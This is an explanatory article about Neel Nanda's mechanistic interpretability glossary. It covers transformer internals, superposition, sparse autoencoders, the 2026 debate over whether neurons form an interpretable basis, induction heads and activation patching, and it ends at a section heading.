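# Neel Nanda's Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer and Glossary

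## What the glossary is and how it describes a transformer

*A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* is a reference document by the researcher Neel Nanda. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a neural network uses its weights, the numbers inside it, to compute its outputs. An automatic training process sets the weights, and no programmer writes down the procedure the finished network follows, so researchers have to recover it afterwards. Nanda compares this to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program, the machine instructions a computer runs. The glossary concentrates on language models, which predict text, and on the transformer, the design that nearly all of them share.

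Nanda released the glossary on 21 December 2022, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability*, his index of technical posts. The main version is on Dynalist, an outlining tool where readers can fold and unfold nested bullet points. His website has a plain HTML copy, about 200,000 characters long, which he calls "janky". He announced the glossary on the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers discuss AI safety.

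Nanda wrote the glossary as an independent researcher. He had earned a mathematics degree at Cambridge and then worked on language model interpretability under Chris Olah at the AI company Anthropic, as he recounts in *About Me*. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him around late 2022 for the podcast AXRP, said he was producing resources to build up the field and would soon join DeepMind. Nanda later ran the mechanistic interpretability team there.

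The field had plenty of jargon, and the definitions were scattered across papers that Nanda thought were well written but not designed as introductions. He wanted a canonical source where readers could look up unfamiliar terms they met in papers. Newcomers could also read it from the top as an overview of the field, following links when confused and skipping tangents when bored.

The order of the contents suits the second use. General ideas come first: features (properties of the input that a model represents internally), circuits (the parts of a model that carry out one understandable computation) and superposition (packing more features into a layer than it has dimensions). A refresher on linear algebra and machine learning follows, then a long account of the transformer. The glossary then covers the field's main findings about language models, its techniques and its software, and ends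 with a list of models worth knowing.

Unusually for a reference work, Nanda follows definitions with how he thinks about the concepts, including his likes and dislikes. He says he hates one popular method of encoding word order. He warns that the usual explanation for why a certain normalisation step helps is the kind of intuition that "can easily be total BS". He calls the central term, "feature", fuzzy and non-rigorous, and "circuit" is no better defined. A few entries in the HTML copy, such as the one on prompt engineering, break off. Nanda invented some of the vocabulary and generally says so where it appears. The glossary is therefore a good guide to what one well-placed researcher believed in December 2022, but a less reliable guide to what the field had agreed on. This difference matters least in the description of the transformer, because most of that description is arithmetic that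 anyone can check.

### From tokens to logits

The glossary uses GPT-2, a family of OpenAI text predictors, as its example, particularly the smallest version, GPT-2 Small. Nanda regards later models such as GPT-3 and PaLM as variations on essentially the same design.

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. A procedure called byte-pair encoding builds this vocabulary. It starts with 256 basic characters, finds the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats the step about 50,000 times. Common strings therefore take fewer tokens. Nanda counts five tokens in "antidisestablishmentarianism" and fifteen in random typing of about the same length. A token usually includes the space before it, so " Tower" and "Tower" are different entries.

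The embedding is a lookup table, $W_E$, that turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It has one learned row per vocabulary entry, and in GPT-2 Small each row has 768 numbers. A second learned table supplies a vector for each position in the text, because attention would otherwise treat all positions alike. The model adds the two vectors.

This sum is the starting value of what Nanda calls the central object of a transformer, the residual stream. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, or blocks, and each contains an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, an old and simple kind of network). Every one of these 24 sublayers takes the current stream as input and adds its output back in. At any position, the final stream is therefore

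$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{start}} + \sum_{l=1}^{12} \left(\text{attn}_l + \text{mlp}_l\right).$$

Textbooks usually describe a network as a chain in which each layer feeds the next, with "skip connections" that carry the input around a layer. This is algebraically the same as the residual stream, but Nanda finds it less helpful because the running sum carries far more than any single layer contributes, and a layer's output often isn't used until two or more layers later. The picture of the stream as a shared channel comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the Anthropic paper on which much of this part of the glossary is based. In the paper's terms, a layer "reads" from the stream by a linear map and "writes" to it by addition. What a layer writes stays in the stream unless another layer adds its negative, and the paper reports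 hints that some components do this.

The sum also explains much of the field's later practice. Any linear measurement of the final stream splits exactly into one contribution per component, so a researcher can ask how much each one added to a given prediction.

Space in the stream is scarce. Each position has its own stream, whose 768 numbers have to hold everything that later layers will need there, while each MLP layer alone has 3,072 neurons. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers. They expected activations in such a bottleneck to be unusually hard to interpret.

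An MLP layer processes each position by itself. It multiplies the 768 numbers by a matrix $W_{in}$ to get 3,072 numbers, passes each through a curve called GELU, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and flattens large negative ones to nearly zero, and multiplies by a second matrix $W_{out}$ to return to 768. Leaving out constant terms,

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \text{GELU}(xW_{in})\,W_{out} = \sum_{i=1}^{3072} n_i\, w_i,$$

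where $n_i$ is the value of the $i$-th hidden unit after GELU and $w_i$ is the $i$-th row of $W_{out}$. These hidden units are the neurons. Each has an input direction, which determines when it fires, and an output direction, which it adds to the stream in proportion to how strongly it fires. GELU treats every unit separately, so the layer is a sum of 3,072 neurons working in parallel. Nanda keeps the word for these units alone: on his usage there is no such thing as a residual stream neuron or an attention head neuron.

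Before any layer reads the stream, LayerNorm rescales the vector. It subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and then multiplies and shifts each entry by learned amounts. Only the division is non-linear. It gives the vector a variance of 1, and so a length of about 28 for 768 entries. Nanda loosely says that the vector has norm 1 before the learned adjustment, but the difference doesn't affect his account.

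At the end comes the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ that maps the final stream to one number for each of the 50,000 vocabulary entries. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged, and a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable. The model produces a full set of logits at every position, so a text of $n$ tokens yields $n$ predictions, and the logits at position $k$ are for token $k+1$. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. To prevent the model from seeing the token it has to predict, GPT-2 lets information move only forwards, so the output at position $k$ depends only on the first $k$ tokens.

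One term in the sum comes from the current token's embedding going straight to the unembedding, which contributes $W_E W_U$ to the logits (ignoring LayerNorm). This is all that a model with no layers could compute. It depends only on the current token, so at best it can learn which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that " Obama" follows " Barack". GPT-2 uses the same table at both ends, with $W_U = W_E^T$, which Nanda calls "wildly unprincipled and annoying". The problem is that $W_E W_E^T$ is symmetric, so this path has to favour " The" after a full stop exactly as much as a full stop after " The", and other parts of the model must correct for this.

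### What an attention head does

Attention heads move information between positions, which none of the components described so far can do. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model has to predict the next token from the residual stream at " in". The embedding of " in" contains nothing about towers, so attention heads have to bring that information from earlier positions. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all, and each works internally with vectors of 64 numbers.

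Code for transformers usually joins the 12 heads' results end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that cutting this matrix into 12 blocks, one per head, and adding up the separate products gives the same answer. Because the heads in a layer do not interact and their outputs add up to the layer's output, researchers can study each head as a unit.

A head's computation has two steps. The first determines how much to attend to each position. The head computes a query and a key from the residual stream at each position, using the linear maps $W_Q$ and $W_K$ (each 768 by 64). It then takes the dot product of the destination position's query with the key of each source position up to and including the destination. This gives a score for each source, which is high when the two vectors align. GPT-2 also divides every score by 8, the square root of 64, but this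 constant can be absorbed into $W_Q$. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, called the attention pattern.

The second step determines what to copy. Another linear map, $W_V$, turns the stream at each source position into a value of 64 numbers. The head takes an average of these values, weighted by attention. A final map, $W_O$, expands the average back to 768 numbers, which the head adds to the stream at the destination.

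In Nanda's example, the query at " in" might encode a search for the last token of a proper noun, and the key at " Tower" encodes that it is one. Their dot product is large, so the softmax puts nearly all the attention weight on " Tower". The value at " Tower" carries the information "located in Paris", and $W_O$ turns it into a direction that the unembedding maps to a high logit for " Paris".

In this example, earlier layers, probably MLPs, have already looked up the Eiffel Tower's location and stored it in the residual stream at " Tower", and the head only moves it. The key comes from a feature that earlier layers built out of " Eiffel" and " Tower" together, not from the word " Tower" alone. This is why Nanda insists that heads move information between positions rather than between tokens.

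The example is an illustration, not an experimental result, and Nanda describes a simpler mechanism that would produce the same output. A model could make all city names more likely after " in", and separately make " Paris" more likely whenever " Eiffel" has appeared earlier. That would complete the sentence correctly without any lookup, so a right answer on this one prompt doesn't show which mechanism the model uses. The simpler mechanism would also make " Paris" more likely after "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The Colosseum is in", where it is the wrong answer.

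### Two matrices per head

Queries, keys and values are intermediate results, and they drop out of the algebra. Let $x$ be the matrix of streams that the head reads, one row of 768 numbers for each of $n$ positions. Then the scores are

$$(xW_Q)(xW_K)^T = x\,W_Q W_K^T\,x^T,$$

and, writing $A$ for the attention pattern, the output is

$$A\,x\,W_V W_O.$$

Two 768-by-768 matrices summarize the head. The query-key matrix $W_Q W_K^T$ determines where it attends, and the output-value matrix $W_V W_O$ determines what it copies. Both have rank at most 64, because the matrices multiplied to form each one share an inner dimension of 64. Doubling every entry of $W_Q$ and halving every entry of $W_K$ leaves every score unchanged, which is a good reason to study the product rather than rely on individual coordinates of a query or key.

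The glossary's formula for the query-key matrix mixes two conventions. Nanda defines the queries as $xW_Q$, but then writes the matrix as $W_Q^T W_K$ and the scores as $x^T(W_Q^T W_K)x$. With his shapes, $W_Q^T W_K$ is 64 by 64 and cannot multiply a stream of width 768. The expression comes from a paper by Elhage and colleagues, who treat the stream at a position as a column and multiply from the left, so their $W_Q$ is 64 by 768 and the product has the right size. Nanda converts the output-value matrix to rows correctly and adds a "Sorry!" about the mismatch between paper and code. He also uses the term "QK circuit" differently. In the paper, it means the matrix with the embeddings multiplied in on both sides, about 50,000 by 50,000, which Nanda calls the full QK-circuit.

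$A$ acts across positions and $W_V W_O$ acts on each position's vector, so the destination token affects how much the head copies from a source but not what it copies. Elhage and colleagues found errors caused by this separation in one-layer models. If a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". A model can avoid this error by using different heads for the two phrases.

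With the attention patterns from a run held fixed, every head is a linear map, and a model made only of attention layers is linear from end to end (again setting LayerNorm aside). This linearity made such models tractable for Elhage and colleagues, who analysed attention-only transformers of at most two layers. They called the omission of MLP layers a major weakness of the work and reported much less success in understanding those layers. In GPT-2 Small, MLP layers hold about two thirds of the weights outside the embeddings. Each of the model's 12 layers has about 2.4 million weights in its four attention matrices and 4.7 million in its two MLP matrices, which adds up to the 85 million parameters Nanda gives for the model without its embeddings.

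## Features and superposition: are neurons or directions the right units?

A researcher can know that a transformer adds the outputs of its heads and MLP layers into a residual stream without knowing what any of the numbers mean. To interpret them, the researcher must first choose which quantities to study. In 2022 Nanda thought directions were the right choice and that, in language models, neurons mostly weren't. Much of the field worked on that basis for the next few years, but in the autumn of 2026 several researchers argued that the field had been wrong about neurons.

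### Features as directions

On Nanda's account, a network represents a feature as a direction in activation space, the space of possible activations. If the unit vector $d$ is the direction for "this text is Python code", the strength of that feature in an activation $x$ is the projection $x \cdot d$. He reasons that later layers can do little with an activation except multiply it by matrices and add the results, and projection is about the simplest such operation. A neuron's input weights are also a direction, so one neuron can pick up a single feature or a weighted mix of several. Features with separate directions can vary independently, and if the directions are orthogonal, projection recovers each feature's strength exactly.

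This claim is stronger than saying that the information is somewhere in the model, which would be true if any function, however convoluted, could recover the feature. Nanda also saw a weakness in the stronger claim, which is that a yes-or-no feature doesn't need its own direction. A model could put three such features on one line, with 0.4 standing for feature A, 0.6 for feature B and 1.0 for feature C. He thought that in practice, though, most features come with degrees of evidence, which the size of the number has to record.

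The individual coordinates of the residual stream are poor candidates for features, because nothing in the architecture makes a coordinate more meaningful than any other direction. If someone rotates the stream by changing every matrix that writes to it, and builds the reverse rotation into every matrix that reads from it, all 768 values change but the model's outputs stay the same (LayerNorm complicates this slightly).

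Inside an MLP layer, by contrast, the choice of coordinates matters, because the non-linearity acts on each coordinate separately. Suppose two neurons have inputs (1, −1) and the non-linearity is, for simplicity, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is (1, 0). If the inputs are first rotated by 45 degrees, to (√2, 0), ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. Nanda calls a basis, or set of coordinate axes, privileged when the architecture alone gives a reason to expect its coordinates to mean something, as it does here. He treats privilege as a matter of degree, since numerical rounding and Adam, a common training algorithm, slightly favour the existing coordinates everywhere.

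A privileged basis may still not be interpretable. "Features as neurons" is the further hypothesis that each neuron represents one feature. Nanda thought the evidence mostly supported this for InceptionV1, an image classifier in which every activation comes directly after a ReLU, but he judged it "at best only slightly true for transformers".

### More features than dimensions

Nanda defines superposition as representing more than $n$ features in an $n$-dimensional activation space. Each feature still has a direction, but the directions can't all be orthogonal, so projecting an activation onto one picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. An activation also no longer splits into features in a unique way, because infinitely many combinations of the directions add up to the same vector.

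A single neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several features, such as pictures of dice and pictures of poets. Polysemanticity is easy to confuse with superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Superposition requires some neurons to be polysemantic, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. Suppose a layer has two neurons, which can take positive or negative values, and represents one feature along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the two directions are orthogonal, so a researcher can rotate the axes to line up with them and recover each feature perfectly.

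Nanda coined terms for the two places where superposition can occur in a transformer. Bottleneck superposition concerns storage. The residual stream, and the queries, keys and values inside attention heads, hold more features than they have dimensions while passing them from one linear map to the next. He found this unsurprising because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has to fit through 768 dimensions. Neuron superposition concerns computation, and occurs when a model uses $n$ non-linearities to process more than $n$ features. It seems messier, because a change in one feature moves a neuron to a different part of its activation curve, which changes its response to all the others. Nanda didn't know whether it is harder for models in practice.

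Why would a network put up with interference at all? Nanda's best illustration comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 study of very small networks by researchers at Anthropic. Two features share one line, with opposite signs, an arrangement known as an antipodal pair. The stored number is $a = x_1 - x_2$, and the network reads the features back as

$$\hat{x}_1 = \text{ReLU}(a), \qquad \hat{x}_2 = \text{ReLU}(-a).$$

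If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, then $a = 1$ and both readings are correct. If both features are present with strength 1, they cancel and both readings are wrongly zero. If each feature is independently present 1% of the time, exactly one is present $2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 1.98\%$ of the time (Nanda rounds this to 2%), and both are present 0.01% of the time. So when at least one feature is present, the readings are correct 198 times for every time they are wrong.

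The alternative is to give the whole line to feature 1 and drop feature 2. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, with probability $p$ of being 1, and we measure squared error. Dropping feature 2 gives an error of 1 whenever it occurs, which averages $p$. Sharing the line gives an error of 2 whenever both occur, which averages $2p^2$. At $p = 0.01$, the average error is 0.01 for dropping and 0.0002 for sharing, which is fifty times smaller. Sharing is better for any $p$ below one half. If feature 2 matters only $w$ times as much as feature 1, the average errors become $wp$ and $(1+w)p^2$, so sharing is better when $p < w/(1+w)$. The less feature 2 matters, the rarer the features must be for sharing to be better. If feature 2 is a tenth as important, each feature must be present less than about 9% of the time.

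The toy networks also arranged features in regular shapes, such as four features at the corners of a tetrahedron in three dimensions. Features that often occurred together ended up closer to orthogonal, while those that seldom did were more likely to share a subspace. In the experiments on neuron superposition, a neuron carrying two features gave one of them a much larger weight, and a separate neuron corrected the resulting error. Nanda thought it "Extremely unclear!" whether the geometry carried over to real models, though he would have bet on antipodal pairs. He expected some superposition everywhere because useful features, ranked by importance, have a very long tail (his example is whether a text comes from a glossary of mechanistic interpretability). Some feature in that tail will always be rare enough to be worth representing in superposition.

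### Learned dictionaries

If superposition is common, interpreting a layer requires finding more directions than the layer has dimensions. The glossary has an entry for sparse coding, the mathematics of finding such a set of directions so that each data vector is a sum of only a few of them. It has no entry for the sparse autoencoder, which became the standard tool for this soon after the glossary was written.

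A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f$, and its decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

Each column of $W_d$ is a direction, one entry in the dictionary, and $f_i$ gives its strength. Training minimises

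$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|,$$

where the first term rewards accurate rebuilding and the second pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero. Designers usually fix the columns of $W_d$ at length 1, since the network could otherwise evade the penalty by shrinking $f$ and stretching the directions.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic made the best early case for the method in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They took a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and learned a dictionary of 4,096 features from its neuron activations. A human rater then scored samples of neurons and features on a 14-point interpretability rubric without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. As the superposition hypothesis predicts, the same activations were much easier to interpret along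 the learned directions than along individual neurons.

Sparse autoencoders' dictionaries left out information that models use. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that replacing the residual stream at a single layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction usually worsened a language model's predictions to about the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying circuits would require inserting several autoencoders at once. Nanda replied that this seemed true, although the conversion to computing power is hard to do well, and guessed that sparse autoencoders could be useful anyway.

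His team at Google DeepMind tested that guess on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and published negative results in 2025. Classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features did worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompt than plain linear classifiers trained on the raw activations. Staff of the interpretability company Goodfire described a similar pattern on the podcast Latent Space, for hallucinations and personal data as well as harmful intent. The disappointing results contributed to the team's broader retreat from ambitious reverse engineering, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Still, a linear classifier works by projecting onto a direction, so its success gives some support to the idea that features are directions, even though it counts against the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn.

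Other work counts against directions as the right unit. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a ring, which takes two dimensions. Projecting onto a direction still recovers each coordinate of the ring, but neither coordinate means anything by itself. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) went further. He used steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way. He trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks depending on how much of it he adds. He also trained two vectors that each steer toward one task, but their sum steers toward an unrelated one.

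If directions worked as Nanda described, scaling up a vector should produce more of the same feature. Hewitt's result instead looks a lot like the glossary's scheme in which 0.4 represents one thing and 0.6 another. But he searched for these vectors deliberately, so finding them shows that a network can respond to a direction in this way, not that it does so when processing ordinary text. His advice to test what an intervention does, rather than infer it from the geometry, is modest enough to hold despite this limitation.

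### Back to neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons because it had misread the evidence. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, had helped produce some of the original evidence. One example was a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. He and Chris Olah had thought the network was storing the car feature in that combination of neurons for later neurons to retrieve. He now reports that nothing reads the combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. Another example was a neuron that responded to both cats and cars. According to a 2026 *Media Monitor* summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

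Cammarata blames the unreadable late layers of InceptionV1 on its architecture and on weak tools. Using later improvements to the architecture but keeping the size and training data the same, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A single neuron that covers many kinds of car in the small versions is replaced by several neurons for particular cars in the large ones. Nanda calls this neuron splitting in the glossary, and gives the example of a neuron for hexadecimal characters that becomes separate neurons for each character in a larger model.

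He proposes that the remaining mixtures come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows offshoots during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also counts the jobs done by each neuron pole, meaning one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. The second caveat is serious, because a critic could fairly ask whether a chain of offshoots could connect any two meanings.

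Counting by poles can also miss superposition. In GPT-2, the GELU curve flattens negative values, so a neuron effectively has one pole. Neurons in Qwen models multiply two readings of the residual stream, only one of which goes through a flattening curve, so their values can be large in either direction. A neuron that represented poets when positive and dice when negative would count as two clean poles, but it would also be an antipodal pair, and a layer of $n$ such neurons would hold $2n$ features. A network could therefore pass Cammarata's audit and still be in superposition by the glossary's definition.

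His colleagues supplied a more demanding test in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. They began by zeroing the weakest 92.2% of those experts' neuron activations on every pass. The loss, the measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and found that most have a single role or one that far outweighs the rest. Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, which a separate judge model had to use:

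- Given a description, the judge predicted whether the neuron would fire on a passage with 95% accuracy against random text.
- Substituting the activations that the judge guessed for a neuron's strong firings recovered 73% of the damage from switching it off, as a share of the damage that was restorable.
- Text written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

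These results are much better evidence than the 90% estimate, since a vague description would fail such tests. The 95% figure is the weakest of them because random passages are easy to tell apart from the ones described. A description that mentions Colorado will separate passages about Colorado from nearly everything else, but it may not separate them from passages about Utah. The 73% figure is for strong firings, where the descriptions work best. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

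Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, approached the same question through neurons' outputs in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. A neuron can only add one fixed vector, scaled up or down, to the residual stream, so a neuron with two unrelated jobs should add something of both whenever it fires. They found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the token "John", although its inputs make it look polysemantic.

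### The doubters

All the sparsity figures in the Goodfire paper come from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, finding how many neurons each model must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning every neuron is available for every token. In all four dense families, larger models need more neurons per token but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grow.

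| Dense family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Even the smallest Gemma needs a share of neurons almost five times the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Part of the gap arises because their count leaves out their model's shared expert, which runs on every token. With it included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, although ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. inneratom-ai also found, in two other mixture-of-experts models, that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens, but hasn't run that check on the model Goodfire used.

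This affects how many neurons there are to interpret, not how hard each one is to interpret. Nanda's glossary mentions "enumerative safety", the ambitious idea of understanding every feature in a model and checking the list for undesirable behaviour such as deception. With 286,000 neurons involved in processing a single token, accurate labels would only be the start of an explanation. Bushnaq's criticism of sparse autoencoders also applies here, because a 2.9% rise in loss could mean a trivial or a sizeable drop in capability, depending on where the model is on its scaling curve.

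Other critics had objected before the November data appeared. *MIT Technology Review* published their comments on 19 October in "We were looking at it wrong", and *Media Monitor* summarised the objections. Chris Potts of Stanford thought Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. The Goodfire paper partly answers Potts's criticism that the essay is a hunch. It hardly addresses Hilton's objection, since one can describe many parts of a machine without knowing how they work together.

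*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a forum reply to Goodfire, notes that a central reason for the field was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Descriptions that fit neurons on ordinary text may be least reliable in those situations.

### What the neuron results leave untested

The Goodfire results concern MLP neurons. They don't measure how many features the residual stream stores, and the stream has no neurons that could serve as units instead, so the glossary's account of bottleneck superposition could be right even if its pessimism about neurons was wrong. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons. She thinks having it everywhere would create too much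 noise, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. If she's right, the clean-up neurons in the toy networks are a poor guide to large models.

Superposition in the residual stream would be a problem even if we could describe every neuron perfectly. Neurons in different layers communicate through the stream, which has so few dimensions that the weights can connect unrelated neurons. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study such connections in a one-layer transformer. They define interference weights as connections between interpretable components that are either useless or harmful to the model's behaviour. Anthropic researchers had earlier noticed that many connections between learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, went unused across millions of tokens. A wiring diagram read directly from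 the weights would include all of these unused connections.

An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations of mixed neurons. If a network combines unrelated things in one neuron only because they rarely occur together, many other pairings would work equally well, so a second training run should produce different ones. If neurons instead grow outward from one concept, the same pairings should recur. Researchers could train the same language model from several random starting points and at several widths, collect the neurons that respond to two or more distinct things, counting both poles together, and measure how often the same pairings recur. The baseline would have to be other pairs that co-occur just as rarely, because the toy networks also favoured such pairs. If pairings recurred well above that baseline, and the narrow models showed coarser concepts rather than stranger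 mixtures, the results would support Cammarata's explanation, whereas recurrence at the baseline would support the glossary's.

Choosing between neurons and learned dictionaries requires a different comparison, on a dense model. Agents would write descriptions of equal length for neurons, sparse autoencoder features and random directions. The researchers would then replace whole layers of activations, including weak ones, with values predicted from the descriptions alone, and measure the loss on ordinary text, unusual prompts and near misses. The units that keep the loss lowest are the best ones for interpreting an MLP layer. In the residual stream, the researchers would compare learned directions with structures such as rings.

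## Circuits and activation patching: what counts as an explanation?

To explain a behaviour, a researcher has to choose the right units and then show how they work together to produce it. The glossary calls such a group of units a circuit, and Nanda defines the term in two ways. In the first, a circuit is the subset of weights and non-linearities that turns a set of earlier features into a set of later ones. The second, which he credits to the research group Redwood Research, treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and neurons. An edge is the part of one node's input that comes from an earlier node's output, and a circuit is a subset of nodes and edges that is enough to do the computation.

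The difference matters most for attention heads. A head in GPT-2 Small writes to a 64-dimensional subspace with no privileged basis, so it's unclear which features the head represents. The graph definition lets a researcher count the head as a node anyway, but then a list of nodes can be correct even if nobody knows what information passes between them.

### The induction circuit

Nanda's simplest example fits both definitions. If " Harry Potter" has appeared once in a text, " Potter" is a good guess the next time " Harry" appears. Memorised word pairs can't account for this ability, because it extends to pairs of tokens that don't normally occur together. Two heads in different layers produce it:

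1. The previous-token head works at " Potter". It attends one position back, to the first " Harry", and writes into the residual stream at " Potter" that the preceding token was " Harry".
2. The induction head works at the second " Harry". Its query encodes " Harry", and it looks for a key that says "the token before me was Harry". The key at " Potter" matches, so the head attends there, copies the token's identity and raises the logit for " Potter".

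A single layer can't do this. An attention score depends only on the residual streams at two positions, and before the first layer runs, the stream at " Potter" contains only that token's embedding and its position. It has no information about earlier tokens, so a first-layer head at the second " Harry" can't pick out " Potter". Nanda calls the two-head arrangement K-composition because the first head's output affects the second head through its keys. In models that add position vectors to the stream, such as GPT-2, another two-layer method is possible. The first head can find the earlier " Harry" and copy its position, and the second can then attend to the next position.

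Nanda reported that researchers had found induction heads in every model they had checked with more than one layer, up to 13 billion parameters. He also called these heads crucial to in-context learning, the use of tokens far back in the text to predict the next one. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested a version of the second claim in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* by ablating heads in 12 language models and measuring few-shot learning, where the prompt contains several solved examples of a task. Performance depended mainly on function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, especially in the larger models. Many of these heads were induction heads earlier in training. The result narrows Nanda's claim but doesn't refute it, because his definition of in-context learning covers more than few-shot tasks.

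### Activation patching step by step

Researchers understood induction by studying models with two layers and no MLPs. In a larger model they first have to find out which components matter, and the glossary's main tool for this is activation patching:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
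3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation, such as one head's output, with its saved value from the clean run. Let the rest of the model continue from there.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the clean answer, then repeat for the next activation.

Activation patching detects only what differs between the two runs. Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a famous landmark, so it does not detect what the model computes about English, locations or landmarks in general.

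Nanda's preferred measure is the logit difference, here the logit for " Paris" minus the logit for " Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, rescale it so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it restored the clean result:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

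Suppose the logit difference is +3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and +2 after patching one head. The effect is (2 + 3)/(3 + 3), so the patch restores 5/6 of the gap. " Paris" goes from 20 times less probable than " Rome" to about 7 times more probable.

Restoring 5/6 of the logit difference doesn't show that this head does 5/6 of the computation. If it passes its result to a later head, patching the later head might restore the same 5/6, and the two effects would add up to more than 1. A patch can also score well by damaging the model. If it erased the model's knowledge of both cities and left their logits equal, the difference would rise from −3 to 0, an effect of one half. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn about this and advise checking the two logits separately. They still trust logit difference most, partly because probabilities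 distort the size of an effect. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

The glossary describes several related methods. Ablation deletes an activation by setting it to zero, its average or its value on a random input, to find out what breaks. Direct logit attribution calculates how much each component's output adds to an answer's logit, so it covers only the last step of a circuit. Path patching changes a component's output only where it feeds into one chosen later component, to test whether the first has its effect through the second.

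### Who invented patching

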